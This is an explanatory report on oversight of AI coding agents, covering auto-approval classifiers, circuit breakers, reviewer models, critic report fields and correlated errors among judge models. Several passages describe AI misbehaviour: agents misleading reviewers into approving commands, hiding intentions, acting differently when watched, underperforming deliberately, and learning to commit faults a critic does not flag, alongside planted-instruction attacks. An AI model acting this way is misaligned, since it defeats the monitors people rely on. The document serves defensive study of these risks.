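After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. This pause is a true circuit breaker because ordinary code counts the refusals against fixed limits and a person decides whether to continue. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier would review about 5,000 harmless calls before mistakenly refusing 20.

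The breaker gives weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose the agent attempts three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that it blocks all three is $0.83^3$, or about 57%, which leaves a 43% chance that at least one version runs before the breaker trips. The classifier would probably treat similar commands alike, which would bring the 43% down towards 17%.

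Anthropic's original design also ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. Under the rules in Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. Unless the operator connects a tool that can answer permission requests, an unattended run no longer has this breaker and relies on the classifier to refuse each dangerous action.

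A missing verdict counts as a refusal. If the classifier's reply is unreadable, for example, Claude Code does not run the command. In XACML's terms, this is deny-biased.

### How auto mode compares with human approval

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it was reporting 97%. The company also tested whether people notice a dangerous command among these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

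The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. The testers also became less careful as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

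Anthropic ran this study itself and published it to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than the owner of a production database would. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Each saw only one planted command, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

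The planted commands may also have favored the classifier. In March, its usual mistake was to read too much into something the user had said. A clearly dangerous command inserted by the experimenters probably had little apparent consent behind it, so the study may not have tested this weakness much. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still large enough to suggest that routine human approval protects poorly under these conditions. The study did not test people who see only occasional flags from a critic.

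Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because users chose their own modes and probably used them for different work, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of auto mode.

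### Tests by other organisations

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks during a two-week pilot. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, whose overall miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

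Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well several agents resisted planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had very few successful attacks to prevent, and most of the difference came from the agents' own models. The test excluded the safeguards in each company's browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

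An independent test found a larger weakness in auto mode's design. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a command's text may not reveal what it does. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes the files from an earlier build and rebuilds the program. But the project's own files define "clean", and in one project it might delete the source code as well.

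Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container before a model decides whether to approve it. The model receives a short report of the command's effects, such as which files changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the earlier state if the model refuses.

They tested auto mode and Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Each task also had a harmless twin that used the same command, and auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the twins while Caper blocked 2.0%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the rates of harm were closer, at 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

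The researchers designed the paired tasks to expose hidden effects, and they ran each task only once. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier for both systems, so the results apply more to the design of auto mode than to the product Anthropic runs. Caper is itself a judge, but its advantage comes from better evidence, which a critic could also use.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent can act freely within its file and network limits but must request approval to go beyond them. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate reviewer model instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. But the reviewer is still a judge, because it decides whether each action may cross those limits.

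The reviewer receives more context than Claude Code's classifier. It reads user messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also inspect files before deciding. The extra context helps it judge unclear commands but exposes it to text that the agent or an attacker wrote.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows the division of labour in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or about 99%, and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

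A high approval rate means that the reviewer rarely interrupts work, but its approvals could still be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety separately. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions, though they considered many of the additional misses not serious enough to block. These results are not comparable with Claude Code's 17% miss rate, which came from real actions.

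Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also say that Auto-review cannot protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks occur within the project folder and would never reach the reviewer.

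After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. OpenAI's documentation also describes a "rejection circuit breaker" that ends the current turn (the agent's work on one user message) after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. At a 99% approval rate, refusals would average one per 100 reviews, so ten in 50 would be very unusual. Any result other than a refusal resets the three-in-a-row count, but the 50-review count can still catch an agent that mixes harmless requests with dangerous ones.

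Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal. It tells the agent that the reviewer ran out of time and that this alone does not prove the action unsafe. But a timeout is not evidence that the action is safe either.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can select the action from a list of recent denials and approve one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which treats the user's approval as evidence and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that type of denial. This differs from the circuit-breaker pattern, where the authoriser's reset is final.

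### Cursor's version

Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can read and search the project's files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives the example of a command that runs a Python script, which may be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. Claude Code's classifier can judge such a script if the agent wrote it earlier in the session, but it does not normally receive the contents of existing files.

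Reading the files may not be enough to avoid mistaken refusals. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a reviewer predict a command's effects from the files it referred to. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the same reviewer received the observed effects instead, it blocked only 1.0% of them. The experiment did not include Cursor's reviewer.

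Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. As in the other products, the agent receives an explanation and can try another approach. The developers also ran test cases repeatedly to find those where the reviewer gave different verdicts, because a split such as six approvals and four refusals usually meant that the instructions were unclear. They published no miss rate, so their figures are weak evidence about safety.

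### Judges and circuit breakers in the same product

| Part | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first two tiers and the Codex sandbox | Allow routine actions within limits set in advance | Permission rule |
| Claude Code's classifier and the reviewers in Codex and Cursor | Approve or refuse the actions sent to them | Judge |
| Claude Code's warnings about tool outputs and subagents | Add a warning to what the agent reads | Flag without a trip |
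| Claude Code's limits of 3 and 20 refusals | Return decisions to the user in interactive sessions | Circuit breaker |
| Codex's limits of 3 refusals in a row and 10 in 50 reviews | End the current turn | Circuit breaker |

The first stage of Claude Code's check also counts as a judge, even though its instructions favour blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs without reaching the second stage.

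Both circuit breakers count the judge's refusals, so they can stop an agent that repeatedly requests actions the judge recognises as unacceptable. If the judge mistakes a vague request for consent and approves the deletion of a shared branch, the count does not rise and the breaker does not trip.

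## What a critic's report contains

The circuit breakers in Claude Code and Codex only count refusals, so they need no detail about the refused actions. A critic's flag needs more detail because ordinary code has to match it to one exact action, and an authoriser who did not watch the agent work may have to decide whether to allow that action.

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent, "Send Northgate the customer figures for Thursday's meeting." Northgate is an outside consultancy. The agent writes an email to a consultant there and attaches the company's full customer list. The permission rule lets the agent email anyone in the company's address book, which includes this consultant, so the email would go out if there were no critics. A critic examines it first and files this report:

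| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Concern |
| Exact action | Send draft 118 to `p.nair@northgate.example` with the attachment `customers_full.csv` (4,812 rows, fingerprint 7c2e91) |
| Type of concern | Personal data leaving the company |
| Evidence | The manager's message at 10:14: "Send Northgate the customer figures for Thursday's meeting." The first line of the attachment: "name, email, phone, annual spend" |
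| Severity | High: an outside firm would receive the contact details of 4,812 people |
| Reversibility | Irreversible once the email leaves the company |
| Confidence | 80% that the manager did not mean to send contact details |
| What would settle the concern | The manager's answer to one question: should Northgate receive individual contact details or only totals? |
| Who must see it | The sales manager |
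| Anything else | Blank |

### Filling in the fields

The harness should copy the exact action from the agent's request instead of letting the critic describe it. A critic might write "email to Northgate", which would also fit a harmless email from the same morning. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, so a decision about this list does not apply to a different file with the same name.

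The critic picks the type of concern from a fixed list so that code can apply a rule to each type, such as holding every email flagged for personal data. A fixed rule should also determine who sees the report. If the critic chose the reader, an attacker who had compromised the critic could send every serious flag to someone who is away.

Quoted evidence lets the manager check the concern without reading the whole record. Code can confirm that a quotation appears in the record, but not that it supports the concern. *HalluJudge* (2026) tests ways of detecting unsupported comments in automated code review, using projects at the software company Atlassian. Its method looks for comments that have no basis in the code. It reached an F1 score of 0.85, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of baseless comments it found, at an average cost of $0.009. Its assessments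 matched developers' preferences only 67% of the time, so developers do not always want a comment that is well grounded.

Severity, reversibility and confidence need separate entries, because a single risk score would hide the difference between a probable typing error and an unlikely but permanent leak. The report also has to specify which claim the confidence entry applies to. The critic can be almost certain that the file contains phone numbers but much less sure what the manager intended. Claude Code's classifier also made most of its mistakes when judging intent.

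A critic's report can save a lot of argument by naming what would settle a concern. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Three results that are not approval

When a critic raises no concern, the report should still distinguish three results:

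- "No concern found" means that the critic examined the action and had nothing to flag.
- "Could not assess" means that the critic ran but reached no finding, perhaps because the customer list had a password. The harness also records this value if it cannot read the critic's reply.
- "Did not answer in time" means that the deadline passed without a reply. The harness has to record this itself.

Neither of the last two results supplies the receipt that the permission formula requires, so the action has to wait. A locked file needs a password, while an overloaded critic needs more capacity. If the harness recorded either result as "no concern found", an attacker could get past the critic by attaching a file too large for it to read. Codex likewise keeps a timeout separate from a refusal.

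Unreadable replies can be common. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 language models for the probability that an answer was correct. For one model, 21% of the replies contained no usable number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the failure rate between 2% and 11%. Most of the models were small, and the one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a usable number for all 320 items.

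A company that measures its critics also has to count the cases they could not assess. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and scored each refusal as a random guess. Leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused the hardest questions.

Even a report of "no concern found" may mean very little. Afrin and Shihab devised a statistical test to flag models whose stated probabilities had become unreliable on a new task. In simulations, the test's guarantee against wrongful flags always held, but the test caught only 12.8% of the unreliable cases with 1,024 labelled examples, and none with 128. They write, "Non-rejection is not approval." In the email example, permission has to come from the address-book rule, whatever the critic finds.

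### From an open concern to a closed one

*Aion* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a research harness with a detailed procedure for handling objections. The harness runs forecasting and similar tasks on data recorded over time, and divides the work among six agents, two of which mainly review the others. When a reviewer raises a blocker, the blocked agent must respond to each issue separately, stating whether it accepts the issue, its evidence, its planned fix and what is still missing. It then requests a recheck. The reviewer replies with a verdict, its reason, any remaining gap and the change it still requires.

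A blocker stays visible until someone answers it. The coordinating agent may not override it or soften it in a summary. A log records when each dispute opened, who raised it and which files it affected.

The same steps would work for the email:

1. Opening: the critic files its report, and a fixed rule holds the email.
2. Answer: the agent accepts that the manager did not ask for contact details and proposes to send a table of totals instead.
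3. Recheck: the critic records that the table would resolve its concern, or names what is still wrong.
4. Closure: the agent withdraws the original email, and the log gives the withdrawal as the reason for closing the concern. The email with the table is a new action, so the critics examine it separately.

If the manager wants Northgate to have the full list, the concern closes only when an authoriser resets the hold. The log then stores the concern, the agent's answer and the authoriser's name together.

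Aion departs from the circuit-breaker pattern at the last step because its reviewers can approve as well as object. Their "allow-stop" signal accepts the task as complete. In the circuit-breaker pattern, a critic's favourable recheck is only evidence for the authoriser, even when the same critic raised the flag. Otherwise the agent could release its own email by persuading one language model that the concern was mistaken.

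The evidence that this procedure helps comes from one case, a forecast of sales at five shops. One proposed method used sales from a week earlier. For the last nine days of the 16-day forecast, those sales fell within the period the agent was supposed to predict, so the harness marked the method as invalid. The run included three rounds of critique and ended with a forecast error of 0.4352, compared with 1.6811 for the same model without the harness. It also took 47.9 minutes instead of 4.5. Zhan and colleagues compared only one run of each kind, and the harness also made the model look for outside evidence and try simple methods first, so the reviewers' blockers may have contributed little to the improvement.

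### Signals about a component's condition

A report can also include the critic's own condition. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, propose this for a system that limits an AI agent's influence over which options a person sees. Each component reports its condition as nominal, degraded or critical. Repeated or severe problems trip a circuit breaker, which slows or stops the output until a person reviews it. A critic that could not open three email attachments in a row might report itself as degraded, even if none of the emails was harmful.

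In tests on 15 simulated financial tasks under several kinds of attack, every measured drop in quality produced a degraded or critical signal. But 45.3% of the attacks still biased the displayed options without triggering a block. That figure was 48.0% both with the breaker off and with a more sensitive breaker, so the breaker made little measurable difference. The signals could reveal only the kinds of decline that the designers had chosen to measure.

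### CriticGPT

A well-designed form is of limited use if the critic fills it with invented problems. OpenAI studied this risk early with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. CriticGPT attached each comment to a passage quoted from the code. To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they ranked highly.

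CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more false ones.

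Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments, deleting some and adding others, produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. This supports sending a critic's report to a person who can reject parts of it. However, the contractors had time to study each comment, and the person who receives a flag may not.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. So the critic found real faults that people had overlooked, but most of its reports on these answers did not reveal a serious one. Most of the code in the study was short, and none of it involved an agent working across many files.

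### Measurements since CriticGPT

OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that this access helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. They deliberately let it miss some bugs to keep its comments accurate, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted comments that maximise

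$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Writing $p$ for the probability that a comment is correct, this value is positive when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that could save 20 minutes is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If it could save ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A critic that watches for irreversible harm should therefore report concerns at a much lower level of confidence than one that watches for untidy code.

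Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for Codex-written code and 53% for human-written code. These are imperfect measures of accuracy, since an author may accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The reviewer commented on 36% of Codex-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a comment as a guarantee of safety.

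Other results are less encouraging. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently rejected correct code as failing to meet its requirements. More elaborate prompts could make this worse, and the models' explanations did not always justify their verdicts. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently stopped paying rewards for security bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Those reports came from outsiders, many of whom presumably checked little before submitting. A company can choose and test its own critics, but these results are a good reason to measure how many of their flags are correct before relying on them.

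### Whether 80% means 80%

The critic in the email example gave its concern a confidence of 80%. That figure is calibrated if about 80% of the concerns the critic rates at 80% are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that calibration alone is not enough. If 30% of a critic's concerns are correct and it writes "30%" on every report, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader choose which report to read first.

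In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues graded 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and random guessing with 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on questions with four options. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than random guessing, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. These were general questions, and a model that judges its own answers well might still misjudge its criticisms of an agent.

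Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined models that recommend items from a catalogue and sometimes name items that are not in it. Their average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, although their accuracy varied widely across catalogues. Changing the prompt raised one model's average confidence from 75.4 to 85.6 and lowered another's from 67.2 to 53.0, although both models named more real items.

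Confidence figures can still be useful for ranking concerns. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested models on football forecasts and found that the least confident group of predictions was right 49.8% of the time and the most confident group 73.1%. An authoriser with ten open concerns of similar severity could reasonably start with the one the critic is most confident about, without taking the percentage literally.

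A company can also correct a critic's percentages using its own past cases. Temperature scaling, a standard method, replaces a stated probability $s$ with

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(s)$ is the logarithm of the odds $s/(1-s)$, and $\sigma$ converts the result back into a probability. With $T = 2$, a stated 95% becomes about 81%. The company chooses the $T$ that best fits concerns whose outcomes it knows.

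The cases used to correct the critic's confidence figure should come from its actual job. Afrin and Shihab found that temperature scaling with only 16 labelled examples from the new task made the probabilities worse in 9% of their tests, compared with 34% for a similar correction fitted on a different task. Sixteen resolved concerns about outgoing emails may therefore be more useful than a large set from code review. The company would also have to review any rule that uses the confidence figure, because the correction changes which concerns pass a given threshold.

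Good estimates do not guarantee good decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when the penalty for wrong answers was raised, models' stated confidence stayed about as informative, but the models failed to use it to decide when to decline to answer. This is another reason to use a fixed rule for deciding when to stop.

### Concerns that fit no category

A form that makes the critic choose from a fixed list of problem types can hide problems its designers did not foresee. Suppose the critic notices that the agent has exported the customer list three times that morning under different file names. No single export breaks a rule, and the pattern is not a fault in the email under review, so the critic may pick the wrong type or report nothing. This is a serious objection because noticing unforeseen problems is one of the main reasons to use a language model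 as a critic.

The "anything else" field lets the critic describe the exports. Aion goes further and lets some of its agents object that the coordinating agent has asked the wrong question. But a free-text field may well lead a critic to invent more problems, as CriticGPT did in its longer critiques. Ordinary code also cannot reliably interpret the entry, so a person has to read it and may find it persuasive even when the critic's explanation is wrong.

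Requiring a quotation from the record for each free-text concern would make invented concerns easier to spot. A rule could still hold any action that a critic marks as severe and irreversible, even if the type of concern is "other". People can then review the "other" entries and add a new type when the same problem recurs.

Adding mandatory fields can make the system unusable. When de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also required disclosure of the model version, their system blocked every run, apparently because the records it used did not include it. A critic should be able to enter "unknown" in a field and still have its concern count.

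## Keeping critics independent of the agent and of one another

Even the best form is useless if the critic overlooks the same problem as the agent. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its slow monthly invoicing program. The agent removes a step that deletes duplicate invoices and writes in its notes, "Duplicates are already removed upstream." They are not, so some customers will be billed twice. A critic might miss this for any of four reasons:

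- It runs on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, and also takes the step to be redundant.
- It has the same information. It reads the agent's note but never looks at the upstream program.
- It has the same objective. Its instructions are to help deliver a faster program, and removing the step makes the program faster.
- Its training was not separate from the agent's. If training rewarded the agent whenever this critic raised no flag, the agent may have learned to write reassuring notes.

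Critics can lose their independence from one another in the same ways, for instance if they all rely on the note. A company can change what a critic sees and what it is told to do, but has much less control over the models and their training, which usually come from a few suppliers.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

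$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between two models, calculated from the probabilities they give to each possible answer. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these would agree. On questions with ten options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree about 81% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agreed 90% of the time, their CAPA would be about 0.47. A CAPA of zero means the models are no more alike than independent models.

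Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

The researchers also had nine models grade written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

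*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, with 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with independent errors would agree more often than random picking predicts. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, and pairs of more accurate models agreed more. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

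Answering exam questions is quite different from judging an agent's actions, but research on models as judges has also found correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people was treated as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

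*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68, because each judge made only about 30 errors. The errors of these frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

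Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time, and on the first set their independence didn't make up for their lower accuracy. A majority vote of six frontier and five small judges was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second, safety-related set, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group did slightly better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

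Shared errors are also common in more specialised work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is encouraging for a system in which one flag can stop an action, though 15 critics would also raise many false flags.

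Changing supplier is therefore weak protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that suppliers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again whenever a model is updated. The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family are more alike than models from different families. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the error correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no detectable difference between same-family and different-family pairs among 15 small models estimating quantities.

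Shared errors are especially dangerous in a system that calls in a person only when its models disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell et al., 2026) found that this trigger misses cases where all the models fail together, and that the blind spot grows as the models get stronger. A critic's flag should reach the authoriser even when no other critic disagrees with the agent.

### When the critic is the agent's own model

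A company that uses the same model as agent and critic can at least start the critic in a fresh session. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of the same actions, presented either in a new conversation as material from the user or as something the model itself had just done. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was presented as its own action.

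When the model rated code patches in a fresh session, the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The difference came from where the patch appeared in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more time to reason.

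The bias was strongest for actions the model had produced itself, and weak or absent for actions that someone else had written and placed in its earlier turn. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work.

A fresh session removes this bias but leaves the model's gaps in knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model and GPT-5.4 scored about equally well but found partly different errors. One same-model review plus one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two same-model reviews. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from using a capable reviewer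 than from using a different model. A lightweight Gemini model had no advantage over the same model. Song excluded one run of same-model reviews because its origin was doubtful, and could not verify the records of the rest.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the direction of review matters. They used 116 programming problems and let the reviewer rewrite the draft without running it:

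| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a different model worked better than review by the same model for Codex's drafts, but worse for Claude's. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three but broke 13 that had worked. A critic that couldn't rewrite code would not have broken them, although it might have raised 13 false flags.

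People often cite favouritism as a reason to avoid a critic from the agent's model family, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for shared errors. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges of child-safety risks were modestly lenient towards their own family. *DistressBench* (2026) found no material preference among three judges once it separated favouritism from general leniency. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

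### What the critic should see

An agent's explanation can mislead a critic even if the critic runs on a different model. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied models that learned during training to reason their way to answers that broke a set of written principles. A monitor that saw only the principles and the final answer correctly flagged some of these violations. When it also saw the model's reasoning, it judged the same answers acceptable. The number of such reversals grew as training went on.

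This is a good reason to withhold the agent's reasoning from the critic, as Claude Code does with its classifier. But a critic given too little information will flag things the user asked for, as that classifier did in the version that wasn't given the user's messages. In the invoicing example, such a critic could not determine whether the finance team had asked for the duplicate check to be removed because a new one had replaced it.

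Song tested one version of this trade-off by hiding the original request from the reviewers. The scores of two Gemini models rose by two to three points, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. Song did not test these small differences for significance, and the planted errors were mostly faults in the work rather than actions taken without permission.

It helps to give the critic facts before arguments. The harness can copy the user's messages, the permission rule and the exact action to the critic, which can also have read-only access to the systems involved. The critic could then open the upstream program and see that nothing there removes duplicates. The agent's note is an argument, so the critic can start without it.

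A company could also have the critic file its flags before it sees the agent's explanation. The explanation might then prompt further flags or give the authoriser useful evidence, but it could not lead the critic to drop a flag already on record. This would cause more false trips, because some explanations are true. With several critics, the harness can vary what each one sees, so that a misleading note or an instruction planted in a file does not reach them all.

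A critic cannot answer some questions from the record of a single run, even if it sees the whole record. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. Any one record of its behaviour could look normal, and only comparing two runs would reveal the difference. The same applies to an agent that deliberately underperforms. A critic that examines one action at a time should report that it cannot assess these concerns.

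### Objectives, training and flags as rewards

Instructions alone can bring a critic's objective closer to the agent's. Xiang and colleagues asked their reviewers to find bugs and then submit a final, improved program, so the reviewers shared the writer's goal of producing a solution. An invoicing critic told to "help the team ship a faster version" would be in a similar position, as would one whose developers judge it by how many of the agent's tasks finish on time. A narrower instruction, such as to report any change that could alter what customers pay, gives the critic no stake in whether the work is finished.

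Training can link an agent and its critic even if neither was used to train the other. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that traced similar behaviour across model families to shared training text and to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Judges that depended more strongly on the model they were judging were more likely to wrongly endorse its work.

The link is more direct when developers penalize the agent during training for each flag the critic raises. The agent can then reduce the penalty by avoiding the fault or by committing it in ways the critic doesn't flag. The method is tempting because each flag appears to mark something the agent should stop doing.

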